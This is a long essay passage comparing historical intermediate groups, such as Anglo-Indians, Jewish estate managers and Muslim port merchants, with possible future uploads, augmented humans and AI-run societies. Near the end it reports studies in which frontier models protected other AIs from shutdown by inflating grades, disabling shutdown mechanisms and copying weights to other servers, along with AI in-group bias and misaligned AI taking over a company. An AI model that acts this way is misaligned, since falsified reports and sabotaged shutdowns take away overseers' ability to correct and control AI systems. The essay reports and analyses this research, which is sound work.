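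The colonial government of India changed its definition of Anglo-Indians to suit its purposes. In the 1920s, it treated them as natives of India when filling jobs, but more or less as Europeans for education and internal security. A 1935 law defined them by descent from a European in the male line. Someone with an English paternal grandfather could therefore qualify, but someone with an English mother and an Indian father could not.

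Anglo-Indians mostly stayed loyal to the British until independence was close. They had little power to do anything else, since they numbered only about 138,000 among some 350 million people in the 1931 census. In the 1940s their leader Frank Anthony urged them to see themselves as Indians, and he negotiated with the Indian National Congress because British negotiators had secured no special protection for them. India's constitution of 1950 kept their reserved posts but phased them out over ten years. Until 2020, it also allowed the president to nominate up to two Anglo-Indians to parliament. Tens of thousands of Anglo-Indians emigrated.

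The reserved posts had made Anglo-Indians prosperous by local standards, but dependent on a single employer that hired them for political reasons. When those reasons disappeared, the jobs did too. Still, the outcome was much milder than it might have been, partly because Britain negotiated its departure and the new government had little to fear from so small a group.

In the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, the equivalent group, the Indo-Europeans, fared worse. Dutch law gave Indo-European children European status if their European fathers formally recognised them, so two children with similar ancestry could have different legal positions. European status brought better schools and office jobs. Most Indo-Europeans supported Dutch rule, but one, Ernest Douwes Dekker, co-founded a party in 1912 that demanded independence for everyone who called the colony home. The government refused to recognise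 the party and exiled him.

In 1945, Japan surrendered and Indonesian nationalists declared independence. Armed groups killed thousands of Dutch and Indo-European people over the following months. The Dutch then fought to recover the colony, with many Indo-Europeans on their side, and lost. By the late 1960s, about 300,000 people, many of them Indo-European, had moved to the Netherlands. The contrast with India suggests that an intermediate group loyal to its ruler is in more danger if the ruler fights before leaving, though two cases aren't enough to establish a rule.

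### Why rulers find middlemen useful

Sociologists have tried to explain in general terms why some ethnic minorities that suffer discrimination occupy a middle position between rulers and ruled, when most end up at the bottom of society. Hubert Blalock introduced the term "middleman minority" in a 1967 book, and Bonacich (1973) built on his work in *A Theory of Middleman Minorities*. Her examples include Jews in Europe, Chinese people in Southeast Asia and South Asians in East Africa.

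Bonacich reviews one explanation for why outsiders became traders in societies with a wide "status gap" between an elite and everyone else, such as lords and peasants. Lords might lose prestige by haggling with peasants, while outsiders could trade with both. Outsiders also had few relatives among their customers, so they could refuse credit or collect a debt without offending their families. Finally, they acted as a buffer, because peasants dealt directly with the trader or rent collector, who therefore received much of the hostility caused by the lord's demands.

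Two revolts against Polish nobles, in 1648 and 1768, show how the buffer worked. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya explain in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence* (2020) that Jews often managed the nobles' estates on lease. The Orthodox Christian rebels were mainly fighting the Polish elite, but they also attacked the Jews who ran the estates. A manager had to live among the people paying high rents, even if the lord who set those rents lived in a distant city.

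Bonacich thinks the status gap cannot be the whole explanation, because middleman minorities survive after the elite has gone, as South Asian traders did in East Africa after the colonial rulers left. She argues that such groups begin as sojourners, migrants who intend to go home. Sojourners save hard and prefer businesses they can easily sell or take with them, such as trade, lending or tailoring, to factories and orchards. They also keep close ties with one another because they expect to live among the same people later. In San Francisco in 1909, employees of Japanese laundries worked 60 to 72 hours a week, compared with 49 in white-owned laundries.

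These habits can make a small group dominate a trade. In 1943 Chinese men were 0.75% of male wage earners in Jamaica but 22% of those in commerce. Competitors and customers may then become hostile, which gives the minority a reason to keep its savings portable and avoid settling permanently. Its neighbours take this as proof that it was never loyal. The theory works less well for Jews and Armenians, because many of their families had lived in the same places for centuries. Bonacich has to count their attachment to an ancestral homeland as a later form of sojourning.

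She also disagrees with Blalock's inclusion of Indonesia's Eurasians, a mixed-ancestry group, among the middleman minorities. She points out that they lacked the advantages of being foreign and that there is little evidence they concentrated in trade. The distinction matters for hybrids because a middleman minority can often live on its own skills and contacts after a ruler leaves, whereas an intermediate group like the Anglo-Indians may owe its position to rules the ruler made.

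### Debts, turmoil and pogroms

The buffer theory explains why people might resent a middleman minority, but not why violence breaks out when it does. Grosfeld and colleagues studied this question in the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire where the government required most Jews to live. In 1897 Jews were 11% of its population, 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders.

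They divided a map of the area into 576 squares and recorded whether a pogrom, a mob attack on Jews, occurred in each square in each year from 1800 to 1927. They found 638 pogroms, the vast majority in three waves, in 1881–82, 1903–06 and 1917–21. They then compared these dates and places with crop failures, grain prices and periods of political turmoil, such as revolutions, lost wars and the assassination of Tsar Alexander II in 1881.

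The chance of a pogrom in a given square and year averaged about 0.5%. A local crop failure raised it by 2.9 percentage points and a sharp rise in grain prices by 3.8 points, but only during turmoil. The famine of 1891 was the empire's largest, but it happened in a politically stable year and caused no wave of pogroms.

Occupations also mattered. When crop failure and high grain prices coincided during turmoil, the probability of a pogrom ranged from about zero where Jews were least involved in lending and grain trading to 12.5% where all the lenders and grain traders were Jewish. Jewish dominance of other trades, such as selling goods unrelated to farming, had no such effect. This pattern doesn't fit a simple theory of scapegoating, because people looking for someone to blame could have blamed Jews of any occupation in any bad year.

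Grosfeld and colleagues think the reason was debt. After a bad harvest, lenders in the Pale often postponed or forgave what peasants owed, because they wanted to keep them as customers. Suppose a lender could recover 60 roubles by seizing a peasant's horse. If he forgives the debt instead, he expects to earn 10 roubles in every later year that the relationship survives. If the chance of its surviving each year is q, his expected future profit, ignoring interest, is

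10q / (1 − q).

At q = 0.95 this is 190 roubles, so he forgives the debt. If a war or revolution lowers q to 0.8, it is only 40 roubles, so he takes the horse, even if he has become no greedier or more hostile. The same uncertainty would affect every lender at once, and peasants who had relied on lenders' patience would face demands they could not meet.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because it comes mostly from where and when pogroms happened rather than from records of individual loans. Jews also did not choose their occupations at random, and if they became lenders mainly where their neighbours already hated them, that hatred could explain both the lending and the pogroms. To check, Grosfeld and colleagues used earlier attacks and the places that published antisemitic books as signs of older prejudice. The result remained after they accounted for these, and comparisons between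 neighbouring grid squares gave similar answers.

Debt can't explain who suffered, however. Many Jews in the Pale were poor tailors and cobblers who had never lent anyone anything, and mobs attacked them because they were Jews. Antisemitic groups had also spread a rumour that Jews had killed the tsar. The quarrel with lenders and traders could turn into an attack on the whole community because people already saw it as one group.

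The pattern also depended on whether the state could enforce the law. In the first two waves it could still punish rioters, and in 1881 it arrested 3,675 people. After the 1917 revolution, law enforcement collapsed. In that third wave, the chance of a pogrom after a local crop failure was about 6 percentage points higher in a square where the Jewish share of the population was 10 points higher, even with the same share of Jewish lenders. The earlier waves showed no clear effect of this kind. This suggests that simply belonging to the group became more dangerous when nobody was enforcing the law.

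### Ports where trade kept the peace

Muslim merchants in medieval India also dominated a trade, but their ports became unusually peaceful. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, argues that Hindus and Muslims there had lasting reasons to cooperate. Muslims controlled most shipping between India and the Middle East from about the eighth century to the seventeenth, because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants together and created a huge textile market that non-Muslims could not enter.

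Hindus could not seize this advantage by force, because stealing a merchant's goods would not give them his contacts in Mecca. They also could not easily copy it, whereas local merchants could divide a long overland route into short stages and take over each one. Any Muslim, even a recent convert, could join the sea trade, so Muslim merchants competed with one another and could not keep prices high for long. This competition gave their Hindu suppliers and customers a share of the gains.

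Jha compared the number of Hindu-Muslim riots in 59 medieval ports and in other towns between 1850 and 1950, long after Europeans had broken Muslim control of the sea routes. About 10% of the old ports had at least one riot, compared with 42% of the other towns. After allowing for geography and other differences, he estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots. Between 1950 and 1995, they had roughly half as many as similar towns.

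To test whether merchants had chosen to settle among peaceful people, Jha looked at natural harbours along the medieval coastline, since ships needed shelter from storms whether or not the locals were friendly. Towns that became ports because of their harbours showed a similar reduction in violence. Ports that had since silted up and lost their shipping also remained less violent, so continuing overseas trade can't be the explanation.

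A simple comparison gives weaker evidence. Of 53 towns with natural harbours that never became medieval ports, 9 had a riot, compared with 6 of the 59 medieval ports. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The case for a large effect therefore depends on statistical adjustments, which Jha mostly applies to 248 towns with better records. Several tests agree on the direction of the effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

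He thinks peace lasted because people in the ports built organisations that outlived the original trade. Surat, for example, is a centre for the Bohras, a Muslim trading community whose charities and clinics also serve non-Muslims. In Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen had competed for the same patrons. The two cities have similar proportions of Muslims, but Ahmadabad is notorious for its riots. Violence there in 2002 killed more than 324 people. Surat also had some violence that year, but it was less severe.

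Protection by a ruler may even have discouraged such organisations. Jha finds that the ports' advantage was larger where Muslims had ruled for less time and Muslim traders therefore had to rely more on their neighbours. With each century less of Muslim rule, a port's chance of ever having a riot fell by about 8 percentage points. The same pattern does not appear in the number of riots, so this is weaker evidence than his main result.

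### Bridge, buffer or target?

Jewish lenders in the Pale and Muslim merchants in the ports both did work that their neighbours needed, but that alone did not protect them. The two studies, together with the colonial cases, suggest that a group's safety also depended on who else could do the work, who shared the profits and what happened when its protectors were in trouble.

| | Bridge | Buffer | Target |
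|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs the group? | Both sides | Mainly the rulers | Nobody able to protect it |
| Can others take over its work? | Only at great cost | Yes, if the rulers allow it | Yes, or they believe they can |
| Who seems to gain from it? | Both sides | The rulers and the group | The group alone |
| Example | Muslim merchants in medieval ports | Anglo-Indian railwaymen | Jewish managers of Polish estates during the revolts |

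A group can move from one category to another without changing its behaviour. The estate managers were buffers until the peasants rebelled. Jews in medieval Spain provided rulers with educated administrators, and Jha suggests that their expulsion in 1492 became easier once Jewish converts to Christianity could do the same work. A group that serves as a bridge can therefore lose its place because other people learn its skills, even if relations were good before.

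Paying a ruler for protection is riskier for a group than being useful to everyone. Jha argues that Chinese merchants in Indonesia and South Asian merchants in Kenya kept trade within closed family networks, so few of the gains reached other people. The merchants therefore had a reason to pay local rulers for protection, which gave the rulers a reason to allow an occasional attack to remind the merchants that they needed it.

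Being able to leave can also help. *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, a post introducing an interview with Jha, lists good alternatives elsewhere among the conditions for peace, because a vulnerable group gains bargaining power when it can credibly threaten to stop work or move away. But the ability to leave could also arouse suspicion. Bonacich's sojourners kept their wealth portable, and their neighbours doubted their loyalty partly for that reason.

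### What this would mean for hybrids

The human staff of a company run by AIs would be the nearest equivalent to the estate managers. At an insurer whose AI decides every claim, for example, 40 employees might sign the letters and explain the refusals. Angry customers could confront these employees but not the AI, and the company might keep them partly as a buffer. Yet their pay might depend on rules requiring human signatures that the company was trying to abolish.

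Employees who stand between a company's AI and its customers could become a bridge if they could change the AI's decisions and honestly tell customers how it reached them. Customers would then have a reason to want them there, and the company would find it harder to do without them. Staff who only pass on refusals would have no such support. If a misaligned AI took control of the company, the public might regard these staff as collaborators, even if they had been the first to raise the alarm.

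Uploads could be intermediaries between humans and AIs because they would remember human life and could work at computer speed. Humans would go on needing them, since humans could not easily learn to think a thousand times faster. But AIs might stop needing them, because AIs could learn to deal with humans directly, as language models already do in ordinary conversation. Like the Spanish Jews, uploads would then be intermediaries whom one side could replace.

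It would also matter who shared the profits. If all the uploads that negotiated with AIs were copies of five people, they would form an enormous closed family network. Humans might believe, perhaps correctly, that the five lineages were charging whatever they liked. Scanning many people from different countries and letting their copies compete would make uploads more like the merchants of the Indian ports.

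The findings on debt suggest another danger for uploads who borrowed to pay for their hardware. When no conflict seemed likely, a human lender might give the uploaded engineer more time to repay if her work dried up. If a conflict with AIs seemed close, the lender might doubt that she would exist next year and immediately repossess the chips she runs on. She could then die because people doubted she would survive, and an AI that offered her free computing time would look like a rescuer. A government that wanted uploads on its side could prevent this by guaranteeing their loans before a crisis.

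Augmented people might resemble Anglo-Indians if a state reserved sensitive jobs for them. It could decide, for instance, that only people with certain implants could supervise military AIs. They would gain secure work and high pay, but everyone else might come to see them as belonging to the state or to the company that made the implants. If AIs later supervised one another, those jobs would disappear. Someone whose implant worked only with one company's servers would have fewer alternatives than an Anglo-Indian telegraph clerk, who could take his English and training to Australia.

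White colonists in Saint-Domingue refused equality to the free people of colour, who were offering to help defend the plantations. The colonists had to accept them as equals only after the slaves had rebelled and France needed allies. If uploads or augmented people wanted the same rights as other citizens, refusing them could turn potential allies into opponents. But equal rights would not guarantee their loyalty. A year after gaining equality, some free planters of colour joined the British to keep their slaves, and hybrids with a financial interest in AI labour might make a similar choice.

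### Where the comparison fails

Historical intermediate groups usually depended on someone stronger. The free people of colour could decide which side won, much as uploads could in a contest among three parties, but they could not have ruled the colony alone in 1791. If hybrids became stronger than both sides together, how they treated others would matter most. Haiti after independence is a better precedent for that than colonial India, because members of the old intermediate group became part of the ruling class.

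These groups also changed size slowly. British officials worried about a growing mixed population, but children took years to grow up. A small, harmless minority of uploads could become large enough to be a threat before anyone had built the kind of trust that took centuries to develop in the ports. Opponents who expected this might attack while the group was still small.

Rulers in the past had to persuade, pay or frighten intermediate groups. The French Republic won the support of free men of colour by granting them equal rights, and lost some of that support when it freed their slaves. Someone who controlled an upload's hardware might edit her loyalty instead. Her past choices would then be a poor guide to what she would do next, and her controller would have less reason to offer her anything. Historical evidence about bargains applies only to uploads who are safe from such editing.

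The rulers in these cases needed the majority as well. Planters could not grow sugar without slaves, and Polish nobles could not live without peasants, so both had work for people in the middle. A misaligned AI with enough robots might not need human workers, taxes or consent, and so might not need anyone to manage humans. The hybrids most like the old middlemen would then lose their position at the same time as the humans they dealt with.

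Finally, hybrids might never become a community. Anglo-Indians married one another, attended their own schools and passed a shared identity to their children. The insurer's employees would go home to families with no connection to the company, and could leave the hybrid by resigning. People with implants might have little in common beyond having had surgery. Without a community, they would be harder for an enemy to identify, but they might also have no schools, charities or leaders through which to negotiate. Uploads are the most likely exception, because a lineage of copies could have stronger ties than most ethnic groups, even without children.

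## Would unaugmented humans become the isolated group?

Uploads and augmented people could work, trade and make rules with AIs in one society that left unaugmented humans outside. A dividing line would remain, but it would separate unaugmented humans from everyone else, including some people who had human parents and childhoods.

### Early predictions

Ray Kurzweil imagined this outcome in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his account of 2099, minds that run as software far outnumber those that run on neurons, and most people who still have biological brains have added implants to them. He calls those who haven't "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", or MOSHs, and says they can't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have implants. In the book's prologue, quoted in *Kurzweil's Consciousness* (Lucas, 2005), he writes that the main political and philosophical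 issue of the coming century will be "the definition of who we are".

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading who had tried implants in his own body, expected something worse. Salon's *Professor cyborg* (1999) introduced his work with the idea that people could stop machines from taking over by becoming more like them. He later told Scientific American that people who refused implants would be "some sort of subspecies", as cows are now. The Register (2008) mocked the remark and asked what would become of "brain chip refuseniks". Warwick told Boran, in *Where man and machine will meet*, that there was no point in expecting augmented people to make a deal with humans, and asked why they should listen to humans at all. He was more cautious in an academic article, *Upgrading Humans Via Implants* (2008), where he only raised the question of whether someone whose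 brain was part machine would have different moral values.

These predictions put unaugmented people in very different positions. Kurzweil's MOSHs are left out of the conversation, whereas farmers breed cows, confine them and eat them. Neither writer had much evidence, and the implants of 2026 still give healthy people no new abilities. But unaugmented people could become isolated for reasons that don't depend on implants.

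### A thousand times faster

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain experiences about 2.7 years for every day a human does. If a human takes a minute to answer its question, it waits almost 17 hours. If the human takes a weekend to think over an offer, it waits five and a half years.

Suppose two parties exchange twenty messages to settle a contract, ten from each, and each message takes a human an hour of thought. Two minds running at 1,000 times human speed need 3.6 seconds per message and finish in 72 seconds. If a human replaces one of them, the human's ten messages take ten hours, so the contract takes about 500 times as long. In that time, the fast mind could have made hundreds of contracts with others like itself.

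Waiting for a human doesn't have to be unpleasant for a fast mind, because software can pause or do other work in the meantime. Computers already do this constantly. A bank's system can approve a payment in a fraction of a second, then sit idle until the customer responds. The bank accepts the delay because the customer has money. Speed would therefore isolate humans only where fast minds could get what they wanted from one another, or where the first to act took everything.

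Speed would also group augmented people with unaugmented humans, contrary to Kurzweil's and Warwick's view. If Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about 10 bits per second whatever their equipment, a woman with an excellent implant would keep a fast upload waiting nearly as long as her unaugmented neighbour would. The line would then fall between biological humans and software, close to the original division between humans and AIs, except that uploads would be on the AI side.

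### Contracts and counters built for someone else

People can lose access to a service even if nobody meant to exclude them or preferred AIs to people. A company might spend $10 million a year on an office that deals with customers at human speed. With a million such customers, the office costs $10 per customer. If most of them get augmentations or let AI agents handle their business, and only 10,000 still come in person, it costs $1,000 per customer. The company might then raise the price, which would drive away more of them, and eventually close the office.

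Technical standards can have the same effect. Stock exchanges rent out space beside their computers because some traders gain from being a few millionths of a second faster. No human can trade at that speed, but anyone with a brokerage account can still buy shares, because the broker's software does the trading. So people can lose direct access to a market and still benefit from it if someone acts for them and can't easily cheat them.

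Governments sometimes require businesses to keep serving people who don't use a newer technology. New Jersey has required most shops to accept cash since 2019, partly to protect people without bank cards. A law could similarly require companies to give people time to read a contract before it took effect. But passing it would require a legislature that still cared about unaugmented voters, and it would be hard to apply to companies in countries without such a law.

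### Do AIs prefer writing by AIs?

Fast minds might also avoid humans because they preferred their own kind. Researchers can already test AI systems for something like this.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked language models to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. Both options were actually the same item, described once by a person and once by a language model. The study used 109 products, 100 papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote the AI descriptions and made the choices. They saw every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. To write a product description, a model used a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement.

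If models write better descriptions, choosing those descriptions would be good judgement rather than bias. The researchers therefore asked 13 research assistants to make some of the same choices without knowing which descriptions a model had written. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written version.

| Item | Model that wrote the description | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
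|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models and people is very large for products, where people's preference is the opposite of the models'. There is no gap for films described by GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary because only six people judged each type of item. They treat human choices as a plausible upper limit on real differences in quality, but a model might pick up useful details that people miss. The film descriptions are the weakest comparison because the models wrote them from only a title and a year, so the two versions could differ in content as well as style.

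Even if the bias is real, the models might be reacting to signs of the writer's class, race or nationality rather than to human authorship itself. Laurito and colleagues point out that human writing sometimes contains such signs, which machine prose mostly lacks. Models that reacted to them would be repeating an old prejudice among humans.

### A shared taste

In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data to see whether each of five models favoured its own writing over that of the other four. For products, models chose machine text 78.8% of the time when it was their own and 77.5% when another model had written it. Across all three types of item, the advantage of a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, after allowing for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each chooser liked machine text in general.

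To test whether that could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned the labels matching each chooser with its own text in all 120 possible ways. In 17 of them the apparent advantage was at least as large, so the result is weak evidence of any self-preference. The test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points, but could have missed one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says readers should bear this in mind. The numbers come from Laurito and colleagues' public records, so others can check them.

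Models from different companies all leaned towards machine prose, which would disadvantage everyone who wrote without a machine. This shared preference would do more to isolate unaugmented humans than if each model favoured only its own writing. AIs would then be divided among themselves, and people would be one rival among many. But a shared taste in prose is a long way from an alliance to take power, and shared tastes rarely lead people to form one.

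Small biases can compound over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose machine-written applications pass each of five rounds 60% of the time, while equally good human-written ones pass 40% of the time. Of 1,000 applications of each type, about 78 machine-written ones and 10 human-written ones would remain. Laurito and colleagues add that people who lose opportunities this way have less money to invest later, and that AIs which mostly deal with one another could form separate business networks.

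Competition might correct the bias, since a company that ignored prose style and bought the better product would make more money. Economists have made the same argument about racist employers, with mixed success. The argument would be especially weak here if every company bought its AI from a few suppliers whose models shared the bias, because no unbiased competitor could profit from the mistake.

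### Do agents favour other agents?

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a test from social psychology that measures loyalty more directly than a choice between advertisements. In the 1970s Henri Tajfel found that people favour members of their own group even when the groups are meaningless. Wang and colleagues divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had each agent share out points between two others. Each agent chose from 13 options, which ranged from strongly favouring the first recipient to strongly favouring the second, with fair divisions in the middle.

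Agents gave more to members of their own group when both groups consisted of AIs. This favouritism disappeared when the researchers said that everyone in the other group was human, and the agents chose options near the middle instead. This happened with all three sets of payoffs.

Wang and colleagues think models learn group favouritism from human writing, then learn a separate rule about treating humans well. The first part fits an earlier study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024), which asked 77 models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Some of the models had additional training to follow instructions or match human preferences. Nearly all the models without this training wrote more favourably about their own side, and so did some of the models with it.

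Agents in the points experiment therefore treated humans more fairly than they treated rival AIs, which is the opposite of what the inversion predicts. But the result is fragile because no humans took part. The agents were responding to a label, and the favouritism could return when they doubted the label.

### Protecting other AIs

An AI that disobeyed its users to help another AI would be much more worrying than one that preferred some kinds of prose to others. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, found this disobedience in all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In their scenarios, a model working for a fictional company had an ordinary job, such as grading another AI's work or looking after that AI's files. If the model did the job properly, the company would shut the other AI down, and nobody had asked the model to prevent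 that.

The models often prevented the other AI's shutdown. Some raised its marks or disabled the shutdown mechanism, and others copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another AI's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and argued that the other AI deserved an appeal. All the models gave some protection, though less, to AIs they had got on badly with.

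The researchers, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggested that this might be "something resembling AI solidarity" or a general reluctance to harm others. They also considered whether the models were role-playing or imitating human stories. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind had recently found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Dawn Song, who led the research on models protecting other AIs, said her prompts contained no such language.

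To tell solidarity from general reluctance, researchers need to replace the threatened AI with a human. Song's team had not done this when Kahn interviewed her, but *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication posted on the forum LessWrong, did. It confirmed the main finding in the models it tested. It also found no significant difference in how much the models protected an AI facing shutdown versus a human employee facing dismissal.

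That is the best evidence so far against AI solidarity, because a model that would lie to save anyone's job isn't favoring AIs. It isn't conclusive, though, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and dismissal is a smaller loss than shutdown if shutdown is permanent. The scenarios also didn't make a model choose between a human and an AI. Researchers could test this by asking a model to give the last place on a project to one of two equally good candidates, a human and an AI, who would suffer the same loss if rejected.

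### People who write through an AI

An unaugmented person who uses a language model to write her applications could benefit from a bias towards machine prose. Laurito and colleagues expect AI decision-makers to favour such people along with AIs. People who couldn't or wouldn't use a model would be at a disadvantage, so the bias would divide the unaugmented population.

They call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax". At $20 a month, it is $240 a year, or 0.5% of a $48,000 income but 12% of a $2,000 income. Free chatbots would reduce the tax, and Żatuchin's results suggest that text from any good model might work, since all five choosers liked GPT-4's product descriptions. Hiring may be different, because in a large experiment with résumés, language models preferred their own writing even to that of other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's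 model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. Applicants might then have to guess which model each employer used. Simple changes that made it harder for models to recognise their own writing cut the bias by more than half.

A writer who needs a model to get her letter read may also find that the letter no longer quite expresses her view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when Google's model Gemma 3 "improved" people's posts on controversial subjects, including 400 about feminism, it shifted the posts' average position on every subject. The shift usually favoured the cause in question, but posts about atheism moved against it. On abortion, the direction could reverse if the text placed before the request was more conservative.

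If she wrote through an AI, she could even lose the special consideration that Wang and colleagues' agents gave to humans. If she sounded like a machine, an agent might doubt that she was human and treat her as a member of a rival group. She might not always know whether to sound like an AI, which would help her sell a bicycle, or like a human, which would help her when asking for fair treatment.

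None of this would help if AI companies stopped selling their best models to the public, because people could no longer get access by paying the gate tax. Laurito and colleagues describe a more speculative future in which only AI agents, and firms with their own private models, can produce the most persuasive text. They might then do business mainly with one another.

### Why the majority would be hard to isolate

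At first, augmented humans would be the ones in danger of isolation. If a million people had useful augmentations tomorrow, they would make up about one in 8,000 of the population. The other 8 billion would have nearly all the votes, property and soldiers, and most companies would need them as customers. The unaugmented majority could tax, subsidise or ban augmentation.

Family ties would also connect the two groups. Suppose everyone has 20 close relatives. If 1% of people were augmented at random, about 18% of the others would have at least one augmented relative (1 − 0.99²⁰). If 10% were augmented, about 88% would. In practice augmentation would cluster in rich families and rich countries, so the true figures would be lower. Even so, a policy of cutting off unaugmented people would affect the parents of many augmented voters.

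This is a strong argument that augmented people would not suddenly isolate unaugmented humans. It is weaker for uploads and AIs, because they could soon outnumber humans by copying themselves, and most of them might have no living human relatives.

Minorities have also excluded majorities before. When apartheid began in South Africa in 1948, white people were about a fifth of the population, and they governed everyone else for more than four decades. But they needed black workers, so strikes and boycotts could hurt them and helped to end apartheid. A society of AIs and hybrids that did its own work would not have that weakness. Unaugmented humans might still have an income, as retirees do, but their power would depend on their armies.

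### When isolation becomes harm

A group can be isolated and do well. About 400,000 Amish people live in North America, and most avoid cars and the public electricity grid. They have taken little part in the enormous growth of the economy around them, yet their numbers double about every twenty years. They sell furniture and food to their neighbours, and American law exempts them from some requirements, including the last years of school. They have kept the skills to feed and house themselves.

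Many peoples in the Amazon rainforest had little contact with outsiders until the late 19th century, when bicycle and car makers began to need rubber. Traders then forced whole communities to collect it, and in the Putumayo region they killed thousands of people. Isolation had protected these peoples only while their forest contained nothing outsiders badly wanted.

Unaugmented humans would own or use land, energy and other resources that a society of AIs and hybrids might want. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power. If that society started at the same level and doubled its use every year, within 13 years it would need more power than the Earth absorbs from the Sun, about 120,000 terawatts. Unless its growth slowed before then or it expanded into space, it would make the planet too hot for people, even if it left farms alone. In Critch's story about automated companies, humans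 also die without anyone intending to kill them.

Even without competition for resources, neglect could harm humans who had come to depend on machines. If people had relied on AI doctors and automated farms for thirty years, and the owners then found better uses for the machines, people would need skills that nobody had practised for a generation. The Amish could manage if their neighbours disappeared, but most city-dwellers today depend on lorry deliveries and couldn't manage without them.

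The law could also do the damage through rules that looked neutral. A court might give everyone 30 days to answer a claim against their property. If most of the people before it ran 1,000 times faster than humans, it might count those days in their time, which would give a human 43 minutes. He could lose his house during lunch. An AI agent could answer for him, but he would then depend on the agent's loyalty much as he had depended on the court.

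The other society might also attack out of fear. A large isolated population with nuclear weapons could seem too threatening to leave alone, especially if some of its leaders talked about destroying the data centres. Giving up the weapons would remove that reason for an attack, but the population would lose one of its main deterrents. The two societies would then have the same problem as Goldstein's two parties, because the weaker one could not be sure that any promise would last.

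Unaugmented people would have the best chance of living safely apart if they secured protected land, a fixed share of energy and legal deadlines slow enough for them to meet while others still needed their votes and work. They would also have to keep enough farmers, engineers and doctors of their own to survive if the agreement failed. Keeping these experts would be expensive while machines did the same work better and for less money, so people would probably be tempted to give up those skills when they most needed to keep them.
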